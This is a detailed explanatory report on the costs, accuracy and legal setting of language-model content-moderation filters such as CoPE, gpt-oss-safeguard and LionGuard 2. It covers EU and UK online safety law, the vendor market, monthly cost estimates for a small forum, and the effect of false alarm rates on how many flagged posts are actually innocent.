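# Cheaper safety filters and the market for regulatory compliance

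## What safety filters are, who must use them and who sells them

A safety filter is software that labels content as breaking or not breaking a stated rule. The content may be a post on a forum, a photograph on a file-sharing site, or a message between a user and a chatbot. The rule may come from criminal law, such as the ban on images of child sexual abuse, or from the service's own terms, such as a hobby forum's ban on advertising. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, describes how large platforms use the filter's confidence to decide which items the software acts on alone and which it passes to human reviewers.

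Until recently, a firm that wanted a filter for its own rules needed thousands of hand-labelled examples and engineers to train a model on them. It can now write the rules in plain language and give them to a small language model along with the content to be checked. The EU and the UK now have laws on how online services handle illegal and harmful material, so the price of a filter may affect what a regulator can reasonably expect of a service as well as what the service chooses to buy.

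### Keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers

The simplest filters are lists. A forum that holds back every comment containing a particular slur is using a keyword rule, which is one form of blocklisting. Other blocklists hold web links, IP addresses or the email addresses of banned users. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), recommends blocklisting for simple, clear rules, where it is cheap and easy to scale. But a keyword rule ignores context, so it holds back a comment that quotes a slur to complain about it as well as one that uses the slur as an insult. A deliberate misspelling can also defeat it.

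Hash matching looks for copies of known illegal files. A hash function turns an image or video into a fixed-length string of characters, called a hash or digital fingerprint, and the service compares this hash with a database of hashes of those files. The best-known use is against child sexual abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, maintains a database against which services can check uploads. As TSPA explains, cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 match only identical files, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Perceptual functions such as PhotoDNA give similar images similar hashes and can catch a resized copy, but they are easier to trick, because an attacker can craft a harmless file whose hash matches a listed one. Matching suits child abuse images because almost no context would make one acceptable. It is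 harder to use for terrorist footage, since a human rights group may post the same video to document a war crime.

A classifier can assess material that nobody has seen before. In the traditional method, reviewers label a large sample of posts "abusive" or "not abusive", and a model learns to approximate their decisions on new posts. The model sometimes learns the wrong patterns. Facebook's image filter once mistook pictures of onions for naked bodies. The larger practical difficulty is that the old labels no longer fit when the service rewrites its rule, so people must label new examples and retrain the model. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research finding that platforms often train and run a separate model for each policy.

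Language models gradually made the rule less dependent on the training data. Several filters built on them, such as Google's ShieldGemma and the research institute Ai2's WildGuard, still use a fixed list of harm categories that their makers chose. Others accept a written rule at the moment of use, a method that practitioners call policy-as-prompt. The operator gives the model the rule and the content together, and changes the filter by editing the rule. A filter that applies a service's own written rules this way is a custom filter. A tutoring site could use one to catch offers to write a pupil's essay, which standard lists of harms are unlikely to include. Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE for this purpose and released a version that runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card. They count OpenAI's GPT OSS Safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian among the few earlier systems designed to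 take a policy as input. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer one, from the chipmaker Nvidia, that accepts either a free-form policy or a custom list of categories and uses a default list when the operator supplies neither.

A written policy is easy to edit, but small changes in its wording or layout can change a model's decision about the same post, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). The paper proposes comparing new posts with stored precedents instead. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that prompts need thorough evaluation and other controls before anyone can rely on them.

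For legal purposes, the useful distinction is between known and new material. Hash matching finds only known material, which someone has already added to a database. Classifiers, whether trained on labelled examples or given a written rule, can assess new material, but they can make kinds of errors that exact matching can't. Keyword rules also catch new posts, but only those containing a listed term.

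Engineers describe a filter's errors with two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter flags. A false positive is a flagged item that the law or the rule permits. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum break a rule, and a filter flags 120 posts, including 80 of those 100. Its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 40 flagged posts are false positives, and the filter has missed 20 posts that break the rule. Researchers often combine the two measures into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.73 here. An operator can usually raise recall by flagging items on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false positives.

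### The three laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers "intermediary services", the businesses that carry or store what other people put online. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, divides them into four nested tiers. The broadest includes all intermediaries, even internet access providers. The second is hosting services, which store users' information, and the third is online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which also spread it to the public. The narrowest is platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *The EU Digital Services Act and UK Online Safety Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, all intermediaries must publish their content restrictions and report on their moderation. Hosts must also let people notify them of illegal content and give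 reasons when they restrict a user. Platforms must also handle complaints, and the largest services must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and pay for an independent audit each year. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from some of these duties. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of those duties explicitly requires a provider to run a filter. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, a host is not liable for what a user stores as long as it does not know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. A host does not lose that protection merely because it searches for illegal material voluntarily, in good faith and with care. Article 8 forbids authorities to impose any general obligation on providers to monitor what users post, a rule usually called the general monitoring ban.

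The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further towards requiring detection. It applies to search engines and to "user-to-user" services, where one user can encounter what another has posted. Slaughter and May note that it covers even a help forum with few users. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), sets out the main duties. Services must reduce the risk of illegal activity, take proactive measures against "priority offences" such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, and protect children from harmful content if children are likely to use the service. The Act leaves the detail to the regulator, Ofcom, which can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom issues codes of practice, which recommend measures according to a service's size and risks. A provider that takes all the measures applying to it counts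 as complying, and one that chooses other measures must be able to show that they meet the duty.

Those codes already distinguish between known and new material. They have recommended hash matching for some services from the start. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), of 16 November, added a recommendation that certain providers use proactive technology to detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Proactive technology is the Act's term for automated tools that look for harmful content before anyone reports it. On the same day, the responsible minister told Parliament that the government was laying the new and amended codes before it (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

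The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between those who supply it and those who use it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's language model and sells it under its own brand is a provider, and a hotel that puts the finished chatbot on its website is a deployer.

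Whether a company is a provider or a deployer can decide whether it needs a filter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. A provider breaches them if it markets a system meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists "content classification and filtering mechanisms" among the possible safeguards and ties adequacy to the state of the art. A deployer, such as the hotel, breaches the bans only if it uses a system to make such material, so it does not have to add a filter that its supplier left out.

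### Who sells filters and compliance

Most services buy some of what they need to meet these duties. The industry calls the work of keeping abuse off a service "trust and safety". *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) sorts what services buy into identification (decisions about content, by people or machines), tooling (the software around those decisions) and expertise. One vendor may sell all three.

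Model makers such as OpenAI, Google, IBM and Mistral supply the filters. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that anyone can download and run it, while others offer access over the internet. Moderation software firms supply screens on which moderators review posts, tools for writing and refining rules, systems for handling appeals, and dashboards that generate reports for regulators. The two trades can overlap, as with Zentropi, a moderation specialist that released its own model, CoPE. Outsourcing companies have supplied human moderators since the 2000s, and their staff also labelled much of the data that earlier classifiers depended on.

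The organisations that keep the important hash databases are unusual vendors. NCMEC is a charity, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which maintains hashes of terrorist material, was founded by technology companies. Although a service can write its own keyword list or policy prompt, it cannot lawfully collect child abuse images to compute hashes from, so it depends on organisations like NCMEC however cheap the matching software becomes.

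Compliance advisers and auditors sell knowledge of the law and evidence that a platform has followed it. They include independent consultants, law firms and the big accounting firms. Some of the demand for their services comes from the DSA's audit requirement for the largest platforms, which better filters would not remove. Shulruff and colleagues report that smaller and mid-sized platforms have also mostly responded to the DSA by seeking advice and getting the paperwork right, rather than by buying expensive new software.

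The high cost of building custom classifiers shaped this market. In the mid-2010s a wave of start-ups, often with founders from the largest platforms, sold automated detection to other companies. Their customers had small budgets but wanted classifiers fitted to their own rules and formats. Platforms or later vendors bought most of the start-ups that survived. Shulruff and colleagues credit two developments with changing the market in the early 2020s: language models that could apply a new rule written in plain words, and online safety laws that set a minimum standard, or "compliance floor", for work that firms had previously done as they saw fit.

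### The argument from cheap filters to wider duties

One could infer from those two developments that once anyone can afford a filter, everyone must use one. This inference has four steps.

1. **Custom filters have become cheap.** A service can write down its rule and have a small, freely available model apply it, without labelled data or a specialist team.

2. **Legal duties depend on what precautions cost.** The Online Safety Act asks for "proportionate" systems, and a measure that was out of proportion at one price may be in proportion at a lower one. In its December 2024 codes Ofcom undertook to update them for technological developments, and the AI Act's new bans measure a provider's safeguards against the state of the art.

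3. **So duties grow, most of all for small firms.** Large platforms already run filters and can hardly plead poverty. A volunteer forum or a five-person company could, until now, say that filtering was beyond its means. The step holds only if the price of the software was what kept the duty away, and not the cost of reviewing what the filter flags, the harm that its errors do, or a legal bar such as the general monitoring ban.

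4. **And the vendor market opens up.** More services need filters, and more firms can make them, because a newcomer no longer has to gather a large set of labelled examples for each customer. For this to follow, the labelled data must have been what protected the established sellers, rather than their hold on the surrounding software, the hash databases or the trust of regulators.

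## What it now costs to build and run a custom filter

A service pays to build a filter, then pays again for every post it checks. Policy-as-prompt has removed most of the building cost. It has raised the computing cost of each check, but only from almost nothing to a small fraction of a cent, and it has not changed the cost of human review. How cheap a custom filter is therefore depends on which of these costs makes up most of the bill.

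### Labelling, training and retraining

Suppose a gaming forum wants to remove posts that sell cheating software. The older method requires thousands of labelled posts because the classifier trained on them is never given the rule. It has to infer the rule from what the flagged posts have in common and how they differ from the rest, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

Labelling was the slow part of building a custom filter. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Meta, the people who write the policy label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and these often need several rounds of correction, each adding weeks. Getting from a few hundred labels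 to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

Those figures come from one of the largest platforms. A small firm might settle for rougher labels, but the sums are still large for a business its size. At 300 labels a week, 3,000 labels take ten weeks. With one full-time reviewer paid $20 an hour, the labels cost $8,000, not including the reviewer's training, the corrections or the engineer.

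The forum then pays for new labels and retraining whenever it changes its rule, for instance to also ban posts that merely discuss cheats. Willner (2026) estimates in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that relabelling alone takes weeks or even months. Willner co-founded Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, and earlier ran trust and safety at OpenAI. Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* that Willner told a Stanford conference that developing policies this way was like designing aircraft without a wind tunnel. A team learned what a new rule did only after it had paid to put the rule into force.

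Once built, the classifier is fast and costs little to run. The older method therefore suited companies that could spread a large initial expense over billions of posts, while a forum with 200,000 posts a month had to recover much the same expense from far fewer.

### What a written rule replaces

The table sets the older route beside policy-as-prompt.

| Step | Trained classifier | Policy-as-prompt |
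|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Needed, as instructions for the labellers | Needed, as instructions for the model |
| Label examples | Thousands, over several months | A smaller set, for testing |
| Train a model | An engineer does it for each rule | The model's maker has done it once for all users |
| Change the rule | Relabel and retrain, over weeks or months | Edit the text and test again |
| Check a post | Very cheap | Dearer, because the model processes the rule with every post |

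Willner's own example shows how quickly a filter can be built. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of real people on a large scale, he built a filter for requests to undress someone in a photograph. He described what he wanted to catch and supplied real requests from the social network X, and Zentropi's system drafted the policy. A solid first version took thirty minutes, and refining the difficult cases took another thirty. Finding the example requests took him longer than drafting the policy.

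Willner concludes that platforms which fail to stop this kind of abuse have decided not to, since the technical difficulty has gone. The argument that cheap filters justify wider duties follows the same reasoning, but he applies it to a rule that is unusually easy to enforce. He says that requests to undress people follow distinctive patterns and that users hardly try to disguise them. He had not tried the filter on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He also concedes that a model may not be able to apply a standard such as "this feels creepy".

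Willner thinks writing a clear rule is now the slow step. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open safety tools, hosts free "policy packs", which are ready-made rules that anyone can adapt. They include teen-safety policies from OpenAI and a policy on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. An operator still has to test the rule on a labelled sample of its own posts and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, though retesting takes much less work than retraining. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for the successor to the first CoPE model, advises users who upgrade to revise their policies and reset the confidence levels at which their systems act. The new model tends to be more confident than the old one, and wording tuned for one may not be the best for the other.

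### How Zentropi trained CoPE to follow the rule

A general-purpose language model may apply what it learned in training about hateful or obscene content instead of the operator's rule. Chakrabarti and Willner designed CoPE to avoid this. Their method, contradictory example training, pairs the same post with several policies that give different correct answers. For example, one hate-speech policy might ban even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another might ban only violent threats against a few. A post containing a mild stereotype breaks the first policy but complies with the second. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two wrong, so it has to use the text of the policy to get both right.

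This works only if each policy gives one clear answer for each post. If the wording is vague, the model can fall back on general impressions and still score well. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted policies on which independent readers would agree almost completely, with an F1 score of at least 0.9 between their labels. To find the vague passages they used a procedure that they call binocular labelling, which applies two wordings of one policy to the same posts:

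1. The team drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels the same posts under each wording.
3. The team sets aside the posts on which the two sets of labels agree. People examine only the disagreements and choose the label that is more faithful to the policy.
4. The team rewrites the passages that caused the disagreements, and repeats the process until the two wordings produce labels that agree at an F1 above 0.9.

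The team did this in seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (defined as incivility towards other people in a conversation). For each area they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. In some areas they also made three to five variants of each policy with small changes, such as taking one group off a list of protected groups, which gave 15 to 25 policies for the same posts. The labelling still had to be done, but Zentropi did it once, mostly by machine, and everyone who downloads the model benefits from it.

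The first CoPE model is an adapted version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model computes with. Given a policy and a post, it returns a single character, 1 if the post falls under the policy and 0 if it does not, in less than 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia. Chakrabarti and colleagues name the L40S as a "consumer-grade" card that can run the model, but Nvidia sells that card for data centres. A true consumer card could also run it. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

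The original paper compared CoPE mainly with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and printed scores for five of the seven areas. CoPE matched GPT-4o on self-harm and beat it on the other four. In May 2026 Zentropi published F1 scores for all seven areas, with newer rivals and with the second model, CoPE-B:

| Harm area | CoPE-A (9 billion) | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
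|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Violence | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

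CoPE's lead comes from its scores on toxicity and violence. Across the other five areas, GPT-5.4 averages 0.84 and the 9-billion-parameter CoPE averages 0.81. Zentropi also wrote the test policies and produced the labels, so the test probably suits its way of drafting rules. But a small model only has to come close to the large ones to be a cheaper substitute, and on these figures CoPE does.

CoPE-B needs more hardware than its predecessor. It uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for any given piece of text, but all of them must be held in memory, so Zentropi recommends a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes. CoPE-B accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content, compared with about 8,000 for its predecessor. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, about three-quarters of an English word.) Both models are free to download, and Zentropi also runs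 CoPE-B for customers, with a free allowance. The company has optimised both models for American English only.

### Models that reason before they decide

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions of roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that anyone may download, modify and use commercially. Like CoPE, the models apply the operator's own rule, but they write out their reasoning before answering. A forum's moderators can read this reasoning to see why the model flagged a harmless post, then fix the sentence in the rule that caused the error. According to OpenAI, the larger version fits on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and operators can set how much reasoning either version does.

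Reasoning makes each decision slower and more expensive. ROOST points out that a model of this kind may produce hundreds of tokens per decision, where CoPE produces one. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms are new or changing, the subject matter is subtle, the operator lacks enough examples to train a good classifier, or a well-explained label matters more than a quick one.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. A large platform with a stable rule and a big archive of past decisions may therefore still get better results by training a classifier, though at a higher cost.

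OpenAI says it speeds up checking in areas such as biology and self-harm by using two models in sequence, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. A small, fast classifier first picks out everything that might be relevant, with the emphasis on missing as little as possible. A slower reasoning model then examines only that material, in some cases in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even with this arrangement, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some of its recent launches.

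A middle route between prompting alone and fully training a classifier is to adapt a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Liu and colleagues did this for three of Meta's moderation tasks, and models trained on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained in the ordinary way on tens of thousands. This cuts labelling costs, but a firm still needs engineers and processors to run the training. Small firms can't simply rent the service from OpenAI either, because its price list, *Flagship models*, now describes its fine-tuning service as closed to new users.

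### LionGuard 2 and the use of embeddings

The cheapest filters to run day to day don't use a language model to read the rule. The Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, used this approach for LionGuard 2, which checks text on government services for harmful content, including in Singlish, the local mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

The method relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used an unmodified OpenAI embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers for each text. They trained only a small classifier that turns those numbers into scores for six kinds of harm and an overall verdict of safe or unsafe. The classifier has 0.85 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as CoPE, and takes up 3.2 megabytes.

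Training the filter takes about a minute on an ordinary CPU. The team also adapted LlamaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, to the same task, which took 16 hours on an A100 GPU. The two filters were almost equally accurate on the team's own test, though LlamaGuard did somewhat better on a public Singlish test.

The team also saved on labels. It had six people and six language models label a sample of texts, used a statistical test to find the three models that agreed best with the people, and had those three label the whole collection. The final training set held 26,207 texts. At 1,000 tokens a text, running that many texts through three models would take about 79 million tokens, which would cost about $8 at a small model's current price of ten cents per million. Language models have therefore made the older route cheaper as well, because they can do much of the labelling it depends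 on.

The texts themselves were harder to replace. The classifier reached an average F1 of 0.80 when the team trained it only on real comments from Singaporean forums, but 0.45 when they used only public English datasets. Malay and Tamil examples translated by a language model made the results worse, and the filter remains weak in Tamil. A new service would have trouble copying the method because it has few posts of its own.

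LionGuard 2 is also less flexible than a prompt, so it suits an operator whose rules seldom change. Its categories are part of its training, so adding a rule requires new labels and retraining, even if both are quick. If OpenAI changes the embedding model, GovTech may also have to retrain and retest the classifier.

### What a video check costs

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compare the cost of using people and models for the same job. They work for Zefr, which checks whether videos are suitable for advertisers to appear beside. Their test used 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid.

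Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and labelled it, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work. Six language models, with no special training for the task, then received the same material as a title, description, thumbnail, transcript and either the video file or selected frames. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video showed alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the corresponding category. Levi and colleagues calculated the cost of the commercial models from list prices, the cost of the open model Llama from the price of renting the machine it ran on, and the cost of the human work from hours and wages.

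| Reviewer | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 3.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |

The best of the cheap models cost about one thirty-fifth as much as the people but made more mistakes. GPT-4o cost nearly seventeen times as much as GPT-4o mini and scored slightly lower.

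Llama was the most expensive model to run, although it is free to download. Levi and colleagues ran it on a rented A100 and think their setup lacked the efficiencies of a large commercial service, which handles many requests together and reuses earlier work. A small firm that runs its own filter could have the same problem. Images made up most of these costs. For GPT-4o-mini, they accounted for nearly $23 of the $25 total, while titles, descriptions and transcripts cost only about $2, so a text-only service should pay much less than these figures suggest.

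The study dates from 2025, and its costs leave out writing the questions, integrating the models with other systems, and recruiting and managing the reviewers. It still shows that the gap in running costs was already wide before the price cuts of 2026.

### The monthly bill for a forum

The costs so far fit into one formula:

**total cost = fixed set-up + items × (machine cost + share sent to people × cost of a review)**

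A forum that checks 200,000 posts a month at 1,000 tokens each would use 200 million tokens a month. In each check, about 800 tokens are the rule and the instructions, and 200 are the post itself, which is some 150 words.

Suppose a person takes 36 seconds to review a post and costs the forum $20 an hour. Each review then costs 20 cents, less than a third of the 65 cents that Zefr paid for a minute of video. If the forum's filter flags posts at the same rate as the example in the previous section, 120 in every 10,000 (1.2%), people will review 2,400 posts a month.

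Among the most capable models, known as frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has cost half as much since the start of December, according to MorphLLM's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens.

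The table assumes that each model answers with a single token. In the cascade, the small model checks every post and passes the 5% it is least sure about to the frontier model, which decides what people see. All amounts are rounded to the nearest $10 and exclude the fixed set-up cost.

| Set-up | Machine cost | Posts people review | Review cost | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $0 | 200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
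| Frontier model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $1,610 | 2,400 | $480 | $2,090 |
| Small model (GPT-6 Luna) | $20 | 2,400 | $480 | $500 |
| Cascade of the two | $100 | 2,400 | $480 | $580 |

Checking every post by hand would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about twelve full-time moderators. No forum of this size would do that, so for most small services the realistic alternative to a filter has been relying on user reports.

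With the small model, the software accounts for 4% of the bill. The table makes the small model look slightly better than it should, because it assumes that every model flags the same number of posts. The cascade adds some accuracy, and its second stage can pay for itself. In the example filter, a third of the flagged posts were false positives, or 800 a month here. If the frontier model clears half of them before a person sees them, the forum saves 400 reviews, or $80, which is what the second stage costs.

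Reasoning changes the machine cost more than anything else. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about each post, it would add $2,400 a month, and the forum would pay more for reasoning than for input. Reasoning costs much less with a small model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists OpenAI's smaller safety model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, at 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. With 300 tokens of reasoning for every post, the forum would pay about $33 a month.

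Providers also offer discounts that suit this work. Each check repeats the same rule, and OpenAI charges 40 cents instead of $8 per million tokens for text that GPT-6.2 Astra has recently processed and cached. If the whole rule qualified for the lower price, the frontier model's input would cost $384 a month instead of $1,600, plus a small charge for storing the rule. OpenAI also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which would suit a forum that checks posts after they appear.

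The embedding method avoids the repetition because the embedding model processes only the post. *OpenAI API Pricing*, an unofficial copy of the company's price list, lists the embedding model that LionGuard 2 uses at 13 cents per million tokens. That is more per token than GPT-6 Luna costs, but the forum would need only 40 million tokens a month, for about $5.

A forum this small has less reason to run a model on its own hardware. At 200 milliseconds per check, CoPE would process a month's posts in about 11 hours. The forum would have to buy or rent a processor that sat idle more than 98% of the time, unless it saved up posts and checked them in batches. Privacy might still justify the expense, since the posts would never leave the forum's own machines.

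Policy-as-prompt saves the most on fixed set-up costs. Under the older method, the labels alone cost at least $8,000, as much as sixteen months of the small-model option. Under the new method, drafting the rule and labelling test posts would cost $800 even if it took someone a full week at $20 an hour. Both methods also require someone to connect the filter to the forum's software. A forum that rewrites its rules twice a year would pay much of the $8,000 again each time under the older method, and perhaps a day's wages under the new one.

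The price of running a filter is still falling, but the savings are now trivial for a small forum. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by roughly 80% to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The cut lowered the forum's monthly input bill from about $200 to $40, and GPT-6 Luna has since halved it to $20. Even a free model would save the forum only another $20, and it would still owe $480 for reviews.

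On a volunteer forum, that $480 of review would instead be 24 hours of unpaid work each month. Both amounts depend on how many posts the filter flags. If it flagged 5% of posts instead of 1.2%, people would have 10,000 to review. That would take 100 hours or cost $2,000, which is a hundred times what the forum pays for the small model.

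## What cheap filters get wrong and what the errors cost

Nearly every post on an ordinary forum follows the rules, so even a filter that rarely flags such posts will flag many of them in total. Either people spend time checking those posts, or the filter deletes them by mistake.

### Why most flagged posts are innocent

Suppose 0.5% of the 200,000 posts on the forum from the previous section break its rule. That makes 1,000 bad posts and 199,000 innocent ones. A filter with 90% recall catches 900 of the bad posts. If it also flags 2% of the innocent posts, it adds 3,980 false positives, and the moderators have 4,880 posts to check, of which only 18% break the rule.

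Checking the flagged posts takes 81 hours a month at one minute each. That costs about £1,220 at an assumed £15 an hour, while the small model that flagged them costs about $20.

The same sum works for any filter. If p is the share of posts that break the rule, r the filter's recall and f its false alarm rate, meaning the share of innocent posts that it flags, then:

**precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)**

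When p is small, precision depends heavily on f. The table changes only the false alarm rate and keeps the other assumptions.

| False alarm rate | Innocent posts flagged | Precision | Hours of review | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 199 | 82% | 18 | £270 |
| 0.4% | 796 | 53% | 28 | £420 |
| 1% | 1,990 | 31% | 48 | £720 |
| 2% | 3,980 | 18% | 81 | £1,220 |
| 5% | 9,950 | 8% | 181 | £2,710 |

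The example filter in the first section wrongly flagged 40 of 9,900 innocent posts, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. If the rate were 2%, the review would cost nearly three times as much. Recall hardly affects the cost, because a filter that caught every bad post would add only 100 posts to the review, or less than two hours' work.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. On a test set in which half the posts break the rule, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate has a precision of 98%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a forum where violations are so rare that the same filter's precision would be 18%.

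A forum can easily estimate its filter's false alarm rate from a random 1,000 posts, because nearly all of them will be innocent. Recall is harder to measure. Those 1,000 posts would contain only about five violations, so finding 100 would mean labelling about 20,000 posts. At a minute each, that takes 333 hours, about eight times the working week that the previous section allowed for writing and testing a rule. The forum could instead test on posts that users have reported, but those leave out the violations that nobody noticed.

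### Error rates on real posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on a random sample of real posts, which makes it possible to check the assumed 2%. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, holds 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the harmful ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand using Bluesky's published definitions, and the team then settled their disagreements.

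The table gives results for the random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe. The last column follows from that share and the other two figures.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | about 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | about 2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | about 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | about 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | about 11% |
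| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | about 33% |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0% |

So 2% is a realistic false alarm rate for a good general-purpose model, but 90% recall is optimistic. With Gemini 3.5 Flash's error rates, the forum would catch 670 of its 1,000 bad posts and flag nearly 3,000 harmless ones. The recall figures are rough because the random set contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points.

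Shieldstral, which has only 3 billion parameters and accepts any written policy, is the kind of filter that the argument from cheapness is about. At a false alarm rate of 33%, it would flag some 65,000 innocent posts a month on the forum, which would take more than 1,000 hours to check. Majumdar and colleagues ran it at its default setting, which flags a post if it scores above 0.5 on any of ten labels. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and probably more misses.

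Small models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran ten openly available models and three others on about 1,400 items from seven existing tests, half of them harmful and half benign. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size, flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A forum would probably see fewer false alarms than this, because one of the tests includes harmless requests written to provoke them.

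Which model is better depends on how serious each error is. Hu adds up the two error rates, weighted by how common harm is and how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. When harm is rare and both errors are equally serious, OLMo does best among the six general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harm. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of benign items and missed 9% of harmful ones. On a forum where 0.5% of posts are harmful, it would become the better choice only if a miss were about 39 times as serious as a false alarm. Many operators would give that much weight to missing a credible threat, but few would for a rude remark.

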